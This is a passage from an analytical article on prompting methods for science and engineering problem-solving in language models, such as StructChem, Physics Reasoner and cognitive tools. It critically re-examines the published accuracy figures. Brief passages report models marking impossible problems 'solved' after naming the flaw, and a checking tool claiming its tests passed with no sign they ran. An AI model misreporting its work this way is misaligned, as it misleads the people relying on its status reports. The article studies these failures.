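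Models sometimes correct a wrong answer and then get it wrong again. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) tracks the answers that two reasoning models would give if stopped at different points. When an answer changed from wrong to right, it stayed right at the next four points, spaced 256 tokens apart, in 82% to 83% of cases.

An instruction to check the answer is most likely to help such a model if it specifies a test that the model tends to skip.

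### Why an instruction to check may test nothing

In Kieser and Wulff's experiment, ChatGPT-4 consistently left out the evaluation step, possibly because worked solutions in textbooks often stop at the answer. Since the model solved the problem in only five of its ten attempts, checking would have raised its accuracy if it had corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled.

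A model instructed to evaluate its answer may do so without testing it. When asked to assess plausibility, it can comply by simply calling the result plausible, which is a likely thing to write after a confidently worded solution. Testing a limiting case takes another calculation, which the request doesn't require. GPT-4o also lost very little by not verifying the minimum in the sled problem, because the official scheme awarded only 0.1 of 4 points for that step.

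The worked example about the loop also sets a low standard. A solver who mistakenly doubled v² at the top would get a starting height of 3R instead of 2.5R. That answer passes both of the example's tests, since it is a length and exceeds the loop's height of 2R. Substituting 3R into the energy equation would show that the mass moves faster at the top than it needs to.

A model can also run a useful test and misread the result. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by a single change. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation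 that the end had stayed down. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, the model ran a revealing check but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, had a different weakness. Together they failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies they stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the warning.

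### Adding only the instruction

Yang and Wang also added an instruction to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and not to solve a flawed problem, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested five Claude models on nine impossible problems. The models rejected the problem in 43 of 45 cases with the instruction, compared with 18 of 45 without it. They did not reject any valid problems.

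The instruction is much more specific than a request for plausibility, which may explain why it worked so well. But the runs with and without it were about a day and a half apart, and results vary between runs. Without the instruction, Opus 5 rejected three, six and nine of the same nine problems in three separate runs. That variation could explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

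Changing only the answer format also produced 43 rejections. The models could answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", but had to name the defect. In a later comparison of both formats over the same period, the new format raised Opus 4.8's rejections from 9 to 30 out of 30. It also reduced the number of valid problems the model solved from 24 to 19, so a format that encourages a model to find flaws can make it worse at ordinary problems.

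Rejecting an impossible problem is also a different task from correcting a wrong answer to a valid one. The closest test of correction is Hou and colleagues' instruction to revise a weak skill, which helped Qwen2.5 72B, slightly hurt Llama 3.1 8B, and improved two other models by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. None of these experiments removes only the checking step from a four-phase prompt, which would directly measure that step's contribution.

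## Procedures that add formulas and checklists

With a general prompt, the model must identify the relevant formulas and likely mistakes itself. Some researchers have written procedures for a single subject. These procedures have the model list formulas before it reasons, or give it formulas from a textbook, and then have it review its work. They show larger gains than Plan-and-Solve, but they also add code, worked examples and extra calls to the model, any of which could raise accuracy even without the structured phases.

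### StructChem

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models*, examined 100 wrong answers that GPT-4 gave to SciBench's college chemistry problems when reasoning step by step. One problem describes a 2-litre flask at equilibrium, containing 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ mol of nitrogen, 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ mol of oxygen and 2.00 × 10⁻² mol of nitrous oxide, and asks for the equilibrium constant. GPT-4 wrote the reaction as N₂ + O₂ → N₂O, which isn't balanced, and calculated

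K = [N₂O] / ([N₂][O₂]) = 5.71 × 10⁶

where the brackets stand for concentrations. The balanced reaction is 2N₂ + O₂ → 2N₂O, so the concentrations of nitrogen and nitrous oxide need to be squared:

K = [N₂O]² / ([N₂]²[O₂]) = 4.08 × 10⁸

Judging by the percentages in Ouyang and colleagues' conference slides, about 47 of the 100 answers failed in the reasoning and 20 in the calculation. GPT-4 used an irrelevant formula in 17 and an incorrect version of a formula in 15. They concluded that GPT-4 often knew the necessary chemistry but didn't apply it well. Their procedure, StructChem, therefore has the model write down the formulas itself instead of providing them.

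| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Problem, instructions and any solved examples | Formulas with every symbol explained, and a confidence score from 0 to 1 |
| Reasoning | The same, plus the formulas | A commented Python program, and a confidence score |
| Formula review | Current formulas | Revised formulas and a new score |
| Reasoning review | Reviewed formulas and current program | Revised program and a new score |
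| Answer | Reviewed formulas and program | Final answer |

The first two stages share a single model call. The reviews can run several times, and a revision replaces the current version only if its confidence score is at least as high as the best so far. In an example from the slides, the first version balances the reaction but omits the exponents from the formula for K, and scores 0.9. A revision that adds the exponents scores 0.95 and replaces the first version. The next revision unbalances the reaction, scores 0.70 and is rejected. The model scores its own work, so the scores add no new evidence, but they can still keep it from replacing a right answer with one it is less sure of.

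Ouyang and colleagues tested StructChem on 229 problems from four textbooks. The table shows the average accuracy across the four sets.

| Prompt | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | GPT-3.5, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 17.0% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Chain of thought | 26.7% | 27.9% | 11.0% |
| Python program | 18.5% | 32.2% | 17.9% |
| Majority vote over 20 chains of thought | not tested | 39.9% | 18.1% |
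| StructChem | 30.1% | 47.6% | 31.7% |

With few-shot GPT-4, StructChem scored 28.1 points higher than prompting with the problem alone and 7.7 points higher than the majority vote. Ouyang and colleagues' preprint did not include the vote, so it reported a gain of 15.4 points over the best baseline, the Python program. StructChem depends heavily on solved examples. Without them, GPT-3.5 scored 10.7% with StructChem, the same as with chain-of-thought prompting.

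### What each part of StructChem added

Ouyang and colleagues also built up the procedure one part at a time with GPT-4. The first row below is the chain-of-thought baseline, and each later row adds something to the row above it.

| Version | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| Formulas, then reasoning | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Review of formulas | 30.9% | 41.6% |
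| Review of reasoning | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Confidence scores | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Python | 30.1% | 47.6% |

Listing formulas first produces by far the largest gain of any step in the few-shot column, at 13.5 points. With only one call, it solved 102 of the 229 problems, compared with 98 for the vote over 20 chains of thought, so extra computation can't explain the gain. But the worked examples changed along with the instructions. StructChem's examples set out each formula and explain its symbols, which may teach the model more than an ordinary solution does. The paper also reports using three examples, but the full prompt it reprints is labeled as having five. Without examples, listing formulas first gained only 2.6 points.

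Even these gains are doubtful, because something may have gone wrong in the baseline runs on one of the four sets, which has 107 problems in physical chemistry. With examples, chain-of-thought prompting and Python both scored 21.05% on this set, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems. Chain-of-thought prompting scored higher without examples, at 28.0%. Majority voting raised the 21.05% score by 29 points to 50.5%, but it added only 2 to 12 points on the other sets. Without this set, the few-shot gain from listing formulas first falls to 7.3 points, and the zero-shot gain becomes a loss of 0.3 points.

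The later parts matter less. With examples in the prompt, the two reviews together added 1.6 points and the confidence scores added 2.3. Python added 2.4 points with examples but lowered the score by 4.9 without them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's difficulty following the code format without an example to copy.

The slides also show how often each kind of error occurred, as a share of all problems. StructChem ran without Python here.

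| Error | Chain of thought | StructChem |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34.7% | 19.6% |
| Calculation | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| Irrelevant formula | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Incorrect formula | 11.3% | 7.1% |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning, although StructChem's distinctive stage lists formulas. Writing out the formulas may have made them easier to reason with. However, the chain-of-thought errors add up to 73.2%, which matches that prompt's failure rate without worked examples, while StructChem's errors add up to 54.6%, which matches its failure rate with them. The measured improvement therefore seems to include the effect of the worked examples.

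A model that lists its own formulas can also list a wrong one and then use it. In one problem, the model had to find the energy needed to remove an electron from a hydrogen molecule, given the energies needed to split H₂ (4.478 eV) and H₂⁺ (2.651 eV) into their parts. It listed the difference between the two energies as its formula and answered 1.827 eV. It had left out the 13.6 eV needed to ionise a hydrogen atom. Adding this gives the correct answer of 15.43 eV.

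### Physics Reasoner

A model could avoid some of these mistakes if it had a reliable list of formulas to choose from. Pang, Hong and colleagues (2024) provided one for physics in *Physics Reasoner*. They collected 1,124 formulas from three textbooks and kept 122 after removing duplicates and results that applied only to particular problems. Each formula comes with a short description and the meaning of its symbols. The procedure also has two checklists.

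| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Problem and solved examples | Known quantities as lines of Python, with units |
| First checklist | Problem and known quantities | Corrected quantities |
| Retrieval | Problem, list of subfields, then the formulas in the chosen subfields | Relevant formulas, as comments in the code |
| Reasoning | Problem and unfinished code | Complete program |
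| Second checklist | Problem and program | Corrected program, which an interpreter runs |

The first checklist covers whether the model has extracted every known quantity, given each a clear name, converted it to standard units and kept vectors separate from scalars. The second covers the choice of formulas, the definitions of constants and the unit of the answer. Some fields have their own checks. In electricity, for example, models often confuse Coulomb's constant with the permittivity of free space.

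Pang and colleagues show the second checklist at work on a collision. A particle of mass m and velocity u hits another of mass 2m at rest, and the collision loses as much kinetic energy as possible. The model retrieved formulas for both elastic collisions, which lose no kinetic energy, and completely inelastic ones, in which the particles stick together. Its first program used the elastic formula:

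v = (m − 2m)u / (m + 2m) = −u/3

During the review, it noticed that a maximum loss of energy means an inelastic collision, and changed the program to

v = mu / (m + 2m) = u/3

The right formula had been in its list from the start, so retrieval alone was not enough.

A supplied formula can also be wrong. The paper's sample entry gives Kepler's third law, which relates the period T of an orbit to its size a and the central mass M, as `T ** 2 = (4 * pi ** 2 / G * M) * a ** 3`. Python evaluates division and multiplication from left to right, so it multiplies by M instead of dividing by it. A program that used this line would calculate a period that is too long by a factor equal to M in kilograms. A capable model will probably add the missing brackets around `G * M`, but that correction would come from its training rather than from the supplied formula.

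The tests used 187 physics problems from SciBench, with solved examples in every prompt.

| Model | Chain of thought | Python program | Best baseline | Physics Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.3% | 18.3% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.4% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 53.0% |

The best baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo was a program followed by one round of self-refine, and for the other two models it was the program alone. Pang and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.8%, meaning percentage points. The three models gained 7.6, 3.9 and 5.9 points, which are relative improvements of 35%, 12% and 13%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gain amounts to 11 more problems solved out of 187.

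Physics Reasoner improves GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 18.6 points over chain-of-thought prompting, but writing a program without the other stages gains 12.7 points. On thermodynamics problems, Llama 3 scored 29.9% with Physics Reasoner and 34.3% with a plain program. Only about half of these problems use a formula from Physics Reasoner's set.

### Formulas and checklists compared

Pang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 73 problems from one textbook, first removing the checklists and then also removing the formula set. They did not test the checklists without the formula set, so the results cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

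| | No checklists | Both checklists |
|---|---|---|
| No formula set | 28.8% | not tested |
| Formula set | 30.1% | 38.4% |

The formula set added 1.3 points, which is a single problem, and the checklists then added 8.3, or six problems. (With only the first checklist, accuracy was 35.2%.) So the supplied knowledge, which took the most work to prepare, seems to have done little by itself. But it may have made the checklists more useful. If x is the gain from the checklists without the formula set, the total divides into

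9.6 = 1.3 + x + (8.3 − x)

where the last term is the extra benefit of having both. If x is 8.3, the checklists work just as well without the formulas. If x is 0, they work only with them. Filling the empty cell would settle this.

The 28.8% in the first cell is also exactly what GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on these problems with the plain Python prompt, so Pang and colleagues may have reused that score. If they did run the stages without checklists, dividing the work into analysis and reasoning did not raise accuracy until they added the checklists. Either way, the score doesn't show that the stages help on their own.

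In a better-controlled comparison, two general revision methods, self-correction and self-refine, used the same formula set as Physics Reasoner. They scored 31.5% and 32.9%, while Physics Reasoner scored 38.4%. This suggests that specific checks work better than a general request to find mistakes, though Physics Reasoner solved only four more problems than self-refine.

GPT-4 Turbo's repair and spoil rates on the same problems support the same conclusion. The checklists repaired 16.7% of wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of right ones, so they should help any model with an initial accuracy below 81%. Self-refine repaired 8.7% and spoiled 26.0%, so it should help only below 25%. The figures for self-correction are harder to trust. Its reported rates, 0% repaired and 6.3% spoiled, would lower the plain program's accuracy from 63.0% to about 59%, but the main results list self-correction's accuracy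 as 24.7%.

The procedure also had an advantage on this test because SciBench took its physics problems from the same three textbooks that supplied the formulas, and because Pang and colleagues wrote the checklists after studying models' errors on the 73 problems. They also tested the procedure on TheoremQA, another collection of theorem-based problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.7% with the procedure, compared with 22.9% for the best baseline and 14.5% for a plain program. The gain of 3.8 points over the best baseline is smaller than the gain on SciBench, but it suggests that the benefit isn't limited to SciBench.

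None of these experiments tests the effect of the order of the phases alone. Such a test would change only the order, for instance by having the model retrieve formulas before it extracts the known quantities, and would keep the formulas, examples, checklists, code and number of calls the same. The closest comparison is between StructChem's first step, which puts formulas before reasoning, and chain-of-thought prompting. But chain-of-thought prompting doesn't ask for a list of formulas at all, so the gain could come from writing the list rather than from writing it first. A prompt that asked for the same list at the end of the solution would distinguish between these explanations.

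### Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting

*A Comprehensive Benchmark and Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparable procedure for engineering, called *Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting*. The model imitates how an engineer works by breaking the problem down, applying the relevant knowledge, analysing the parts and validating the result.

On the Millennium Tower problem, decomposition would split the load on one pile into its three parts, and the knowledge phase would add the density of concrete and the rule that the forces on a stationary object sum to zero. The analysis would then give the force on the pile. Validation could multiply that force by the number of piles and compare the result with a freshly calculated weight for the whole structure.

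The paper tests the method on EngiBench-QA, a set of expert-annotated questions and answers, and uses a smaller set, EngiBench-Mini, to compare models with people. It reports notably better accuracy and consistency than conventional prompting, but its abstract gives no figures for either. Open-ended design, complex simulation and overconfidence remained problems. The method combines a sequence of phases with a request for engineering knowledge and a final check, so an overall improvement can't show which of them was responsible.

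A separate benchmark with the same name, *EngiBench* by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, includes three rewritten versions of each engineering problem. One changes details of the problem, another supplies the relevant knowledge, and the third reduces the problem to its mathematics. If a model fails the original but solves the version with added knowledge, it probably lacked a fact or a formula. If it also fails the purely mathematical version, a list of formulas is unlikely to be enough. Running a structured prompt on all three versions would show whether the phases still help once the model has the knowledge it needs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also found that performance falls steadily across the benchmark's three levels of difficulty, from basic knowledge to open-ended problems.

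### Later models and methods

StructChem and Physics Reasoner date from the GPT-4 era, and no published work seems to have tested either on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. Later work has mostly pursued other approaches.

*EngiAgent* (2026) combines even more parts, dividing engineering problems among several specialised agents, each with its own prompt. The first agent extracts the information in the problem, but its prompt also includes retrieved modelling knowledge and a recommended engineering domain, so even this stage mixes representation with added knowledge. By contrast, *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model alternate between planning a substep and carrying it out. It supplies no formulas, which removes the confound with added knowledge, but the order of steps and the extra instructions still change together.

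In engineering design, even a simple request for step-by-step reasoning can lower scores. On one signal-processing task in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a model scored 73.0 without the request and 69.4 with it, because it produced an overly elaborate solution. On some operating-system tasks, the reasoning led to wrong assumptions about the software interface, or the model analysed the task at length and never wrote the program. *Toward Engineering AGI* treats such losses as exceptions, but a procedure with several required stages could make them worse.

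Another approach is to train the model on structured solutions so that the prompt no longer has to ask for them. Ouyang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on GPT-4's solutions to 1,000 problems. The trained model scored 21.6% on the SciBench sets when the solutions came from StructChem and 11.1% when they came from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chem-R* (2025), a model first learns basic chemistry from a large collection of texts. It then learns from solutions that a stronger general-purpose model produces by following written chemistry protocols, with corrections and hints about common errors.

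Reasoning models may not need chemistry protocols for some chemistry problems. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they could interpret molecular structures directly and carry out advanced chemical reasoning much as a human chemist would. The study didn't compare this direct approach with a procedure like StructChem, so such a procedure could still improve accuracy further.

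A future test could also grade the steps leading to the final answer. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) uses a model to grade engineering solutions from 0 to 10 on eight separate steps, including assumptions, choice of equations, algebra and physical interpretation. The hydrogen solution would lose points for its equation but not for its subtraction. If a formula list raised only the equation score, that would be much better evidence of what the list does than a higher total.

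## One long prompt compared with separate calls

StructChem and Physics Reasoner both spread their stages over several calls to the model, but their results don't show whether the same stages would work as well in a single prompt. Two methods inspired by cognitive psychology have been compared directly on mathematics problems. Cognitive prompting puts eight mental operations into one long prompt, while cognitive tools are separate prompts that the model can call when it chooses. The tools did much better, but they also let the model run code and write more text, so separating the operations may not be the reason.

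### Eight operations in a fixed order

In *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting*, Kramer and Baumann (2024) had models work through a list of operations and explain their reasoning at each one. The table shows the general operations and their mathematical counterparts.

| Operation | In a mathematics problem |
|---|---|
| Goal clarification | Restate the problem |
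| Decomposition | List the given information |
| Filtering | Identify what to find |
| Reorganization | Assign variables to the unknowns |
| Pattern recognition | Define each variable |
| Abstraction | Set up equations |
| Generalization | Solve the equations |
| Integration | Verify the solution |

The first five rows belong to representation, and strategy, execution and checking have one row each. Some of the paired items are only loosely related, since defining a variable has little to do with recognising a pattern.

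One example shows how repetitive the list can become. John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 mph, then turns back. In the next 4 hours he spends 2 hours in standing traffic, half an hour at 30 mph and the rest at 80 mph. How far from home is he at the end? The answer takes one line:

3 × 60 − (0.5 × 30 + 1.5 × 80) = 45 miles

With the general version of the list, Llama 3.1 70B stated the goal, divided the journey into parts, and listed the speeds and times twice. Under pattern recognition, it gave the formula for distance as speed multiplied by time. It did not calculate a distance until the seventh operation.

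Kramer and Baumann describe the choice of operations as an optimisation problem:

S* = argmax f(S)

Here S is a sequence that starts with goal clarification and ends with integration, f(S) is how well the model performs with it, and S* is the best sequence. Even if the model uses every operation exactly once, the six in the middle can go in 720 orders. Kramer and Baumann tested only the order in the table and a version in which the model picks each operation as it goes.

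On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 87% without cognitive prompting, 89% with the fixed order and 91% with the order it chose. The 8-billion-parameter version scored about 70% in all three conditions. The larger model's four-point gain is about 53 of 1,319 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment had no "Let's think step by step" condition, so it doesn't show whether the operations work better than a simple request to reason.

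The pattern reversed on 1,000 commonsense questions, which asked whether an action was wrong, such as making a cake without sugar for a diabetic patient. The smaller model rose from 60.5% to over 74%, although it started not far above the 50% expected from guessing if the two answers were equally common. The larger model fell from 84% to 81% when it chose its own operations. Kramer and Baumann attribute this loss to too many reasoning steps, but it amounts to 30 questions in a single run, so it may be partly due to chance.

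### Choosing the order also shortens the list

The two-point advantage of the model's chosen order on GSM8K could come from using fewer operations rather than from a better order. The larger model's most common sequence had only three operations: goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition. It left out most of the list, including the final check.

A third prompt that fixes those three operations in that order for every problem would test this. If it also reached 91%, the shorter list would be enough to explain the improvement. A model that chooses operations as it goes can also adapt to what it has found so far, whereas one using Self-Discover settles on a form before it starts solving. However, there is seldom much to adapt to in a grade-school word problem.

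### Prompts that the model can call

In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky and colleagues (2025) moved the operations out of the main prompt and into four tools that the model can call. Each tool is a prompt for another copy of the same model.

| Tool | What its prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Understand question | The concepts and variables involved, useful theorems, and the problem restated as steps |
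| Recall related | Two or three similar problems with full solutions |
| Examine answer | A check of the reasoning, with tests derived from the problem |
| Backtracking | The first error in the reasoning, and a plan for continuing from the last sound step |

The first three prompts forbid the copy from solving the original problem. The recall tool is much like Pólya's advice to find a related problem, except that the model has to supply the solved examples from memory. The model can call the tools in any order and skip any of them.

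In one run, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491, the largest whole number that divides all three. Its first call went as follows:

1. The model wrote a line of Python that called `understand_question`, with the problem inside the brackets.
2. The program around the model combined the problem with the tool's prompt and sent both to another copy of the model.
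3. The copy identified the problem as number theory and suggested factorising each number and multiplying the common factors. It also mentioned Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division.
4. The program returned this text to the original conversation as an "observation", and the model continued from there.

The model then called a fifth tool, which writes and runs code. The program used Python's built-in function for common divisors instead of factorising as suggested, and returned the correct answer, 21. Finally, the model called `examine_answer`, which returned four Python test cases and a statement that all had passed, although nothing in the record indicates that a program ran them. The first test only checked that the result equalled 21, the answer being checked.

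Without the tools, the same model answered 3. It chose Euclid's algorithm but wrote that dividing 2961 by 378 leaves 375, when the remainder is 315. Its representation and strategy were sound, and with the tools, the interpreter prevented this arithmetic mistake. The example is therefore better evidence for running code than for separating the phases of a solution.

### The direct comparison

Ebouky and colleagues compared their tools with the eight-step prompt on 50 mathematics problems. The baseline prompt was "Solve the math problem", followed by the problem.

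| Model | Baseline | Eight-step prompt | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's text describes the eight-step prompt as reliably matching or outperforming the baseline. "Reliably" is too strong, because two of the four models scored lower with it, but each lost only 1.8 points, or less than one problem out of 50, which is close enough to call a match. The two smaller models lost slightly and the two larger ones gained. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave models guidance in phases, with the weakest models losing accuracy and the strongest gaining.

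The tools beat both other conditions with every model, scoring 4.2 to 27.2 points above the baseline. The smallest gain is about two problems out of 50. None of the baseline scores is a whole number of problems, so they must be averages over repeated runs. All four tool scores are whole numbers (40, 44, 30 and 40 problems), which would be unlikely for averages. If they come from single runs, they are less certain than the baseline scores.

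Llama 3.3 70B's baseline score looks too low. The model solved barely half the problems, while Qwen2.5 7B, a model one-tenth the size, solved three-quarters. The answer format may be one reason. The eight-step prompt specifies how to mark the final answer, but the printed baseline prompt does not, even though the paper's description of the scoring mentions a format instruction. If the scoring program missed some correct baseline answers as a result, part of the 13.2-point gain from the eight-step prompt would reflect easier-to-detect answers rather than better problem-solving.

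The larger tests included AIME 2024, MATH-500 and problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), through which students qualify for AIME. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the tools, averaged over more than eight runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% → 14.6% | 71.7% → 73.7% | 43.9% → 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.2% → 32.1% | 74.1% → 81.8% | 52.6% → 62.7% |
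| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% → 8.8% | 43.2% → 50.7% | 20.3% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% → 29.8% | 57.0% → 74.7% | 33.0% → 51.0% |

All 12 scores rose, so the whole package very likely helps these models. The gains again depend heavily on the model, averaging 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 17.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. A small model may gain less because it chooses its calls badly or uses the results poorly. But Llama 3.3 70B also had the most room to improve. On MATH-500, the tools only raised its score to the level of Qwen2.5 7B.

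### GPT-4.1 and o1-preview

Ebouky and colleagues also gave the tools to GPT-4.1, and its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from 8 correct answers to 13. GPT-4.1 may have solved the original eight again and added five. In that case, if the tools made no difference, the chance that all five changes would go in the same direction is 1 in 16. If it lost some of the original eight and gained more than five others, the evidence that the tools helped is even weaker.

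The paper's later abstract, for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports 32% and 53%, or roughly 10 and 16 problems. The similar gain makes a real effect more likely, but the baseline changed by more than five points between versions, which is a third of the gain first reported.

GPT-4.1 scored just below o1-preview's 44.6% in the first result and above it in the second. Ebouky and colleagues say this supports the idea that ordinary training already gives models the ability to reason, and that a suitable procedure can bring it out without reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-4.1 could run code and o1-preview could not. The two models may also have reached similar scores through different kinds of reasoning.

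### Does separation reduce interference?

According to Ebouky and colleagues, keeping the operations apart reduces interference between reasoning steps. This is plausible because a long prompt gives the model all eight instructions at once, so an instruction about patterns may affect its output while it is solving equations, whereas each tool's prompt covers only one operation. But Ebouky and colleagues did not measure interference, and a higher score could have several other causes.

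The tools also separate the work less completely than the explanation suggests. When Llama 3.1 8B called `examine_answer`, the call it wrote contained only the problem and the sentence giving 21 as the answer. Yet the reply discussed variables from the earlier program by name, so the copy must have received that program too. According to its prompt, the tool includes the reasoning so far. A separate call therefore removes the other instructions, but the checker would still see a mistaken line such as N = mg in the sled problem and could be misled by it.

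Better evidence for separation comes from *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which models answer multiple-choice questions and may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 8. If declining scores zero, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

p − 8(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 8/9, or about 89%. The task calls for three skills: answering the question, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. One method puts all three in a single stepwise prompt, and the other gives each its own call. Averaged across models, separate calls generally did better on every skill, including plain accuracy. The exception was confidence estimates on a set of medical questions. Both methods divide the task in the same way, so the result is much easier to interpret than a comparison between eight operations and four different tools.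 Still, separate calls may have led the models to write more, and multiple-choice questions are not long technical problems.

Separating the calls can also introduce new problems. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) uses prompts that present reasoning as a record of a program's steps, so a model can either produce the whole record or perform one step alone. Results were more variable for single steps. In a common failure, the model performed the requested step and then continued with the steps likely to follow. Adding examples of isolated steps helped, as did using a program to keep only the first matching result. Similarly, a call that should only list the forces on the sled might also solve for the angle, giving the next call an answer it was supposed to work out.

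### Code and extra computation

The code interpreter alone could account for much of the gain. Megagon Labs' *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning?* describes a study in which access to tools such as a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points. The cognitive tools' gains on MATH-500 are all smaller than that maximum, ranging from 2.0 to 17.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B's gain of 27.2 points on the smaller set is larger, but its baseline is doubtful. In the study, models with tools also often justified their answers less well, because they used the tools' output as a shortcut. Higher accuracy from using code therefore does not show that the phases of a solution have improved.

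The amount of computation also differed. The run on the greatest common divisor took four turns by the main model and three tool calls, whereas the baseline wrote one short solution. Extra attempts can improve accuracy even without a structured procedure. The newsletter The Kaitchup reports that on problems like those in the AIME, a model with extended reasoning switched off did significantly better with 32 attempts and a majority vote than with reasoning on and a single attempt.

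How much voting helps depends on the errors. Aalto University's *Reasoning through problems* explains that voting works when different sound solutions reach the same answer while the wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time and makes seven independent attempts, to match the seven pieces of text in the example. If no two wrong answers agree, choosing the most common answer (and breaking ties at random) is right about 95% of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake, voting leaves it at 50%. Seven ordinary attempts could add between 0 and 45 points on such a problem, and only an experiment can show how much of the tools' gain that would match.

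### What an equal comparison would need

A fair test would count all the text the model reads and writes, including inside the tools, and give every condition the same total. Matching only the number of calls isn't enough, since one call can return a line or several pages. All conditions would also need the same access to code, the same answer format and the same scoring program. Four comparisons could then separate the explanations:

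| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same four prompts in one conversation or in separate calls | Separation |
| The same tools in a fixed order or an order the model chooses | Choice of order |
| The tools or an equal number of calls that only say to keep working | Content of the tools |
| The tools or a majority vote over ordinary solutions | Whether the procedure is worth its cost |

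The second comparison is complicated because a model that chooses the order of tools also chooses how many to call. An experimenter could address this by recording the sequence the model chooses for each problem and imposing it on a different problem. Both conditions would then contain the same sequences, but only in the first would the model have chosen each sequence for the problem it was used on.

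No published experiment seems to make these comparisons for cognitive tools, and related results are mixed. When Huang and colleagues allowed three calls per problem, a majority vote beat self-correction. However, StructChem's list of formulas, used in a single call, slightly outscored a vote over 20 solutions. A first step that needs little compute would be to run the existing tools without the interpreter. If Llama 3.3 70B kept most of its 17.7-point gain on MATH-500, code could not be the main explanation, and the comparisons that need more compute would be worth running.

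## Free-form reasoning in stronger models

With cognitive tools, GPT-4.1 scored about as well as o1-preview on AIME problems, so a procedure may partly make up for a lack of training in reasoning. A model that already has this training usually goes through the phases of such a procedure unprompted, so listing them adds little and may push it away from an approach that would have worked.

### How much is left to correct

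Bralin gave o3-mini 408 physics textbook problems, with no instructions beyond the text of each problem. It solved 384 (94%) in all five attempts. A problem with four right answers and one wrong one counted as unsolved, so accuracy on a single attempt was at least 94%. The model solved every problem in eight of the 20 chapters. It did worst on the second chapter about waves, solving 22 of 29 problems.

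That leaves 24 problems for a better prompt to fix. Fixing six of them would raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but getting six of the other 384 wrong would cancel the gain. There might be more room for improvement on the 221 problems that Bralin left out because they came with a figure or table, which o3-mini couldn't read, as these may depend more on how the problem is represented. The textbook is also popular, so the model may have seen many of the solutions in training.

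Some of the failures would have needed a very specific check. In one problem, a particle moves counterclockwise around a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) m/s² at first and (4, −6) m/s² three seconds later, before it has completed a full turn. The two directions are perpendicular, so the particle has made either a quarter or three quarters of a turn. The model considered only a quarter. But rotating (6, 4) counterclockwise by a quarter turn gives (−4, 6), which points the opposite way from the second acceleration, so the particle must have made three quarters of a turn. One full turn then takes T = 4 seconds instead of 12. The radius is

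R = AT² / 4π²

where A is the size of the acceleration, 7.21 m/s². This gives 2.9 m, whereas a quarter turn would give 26 m. Both are plausible radii, so a general instruction to assess plausibility wouldn't help. The model would have to rotate the first acceleration and compare it with the second.

In another failure, the model made an arithmetic error that a calculator would have prevented, giving the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ as 5.78 × 10⁵ instead of 1.83 × 10⁷. A third failure was partly due to ambiguous wording in the textbook. A problem about expanding air gave the first pressure relative to the atmosphere but didn't specify whether the second was relative or absolute. The model treated the second pressure as absolute in four attempts, matching the textbook, but not in the fifth. Listing assumptions would have shown which interpretation the model chose, but not which one the textbook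 used.

### Asking for reasoning that is already there

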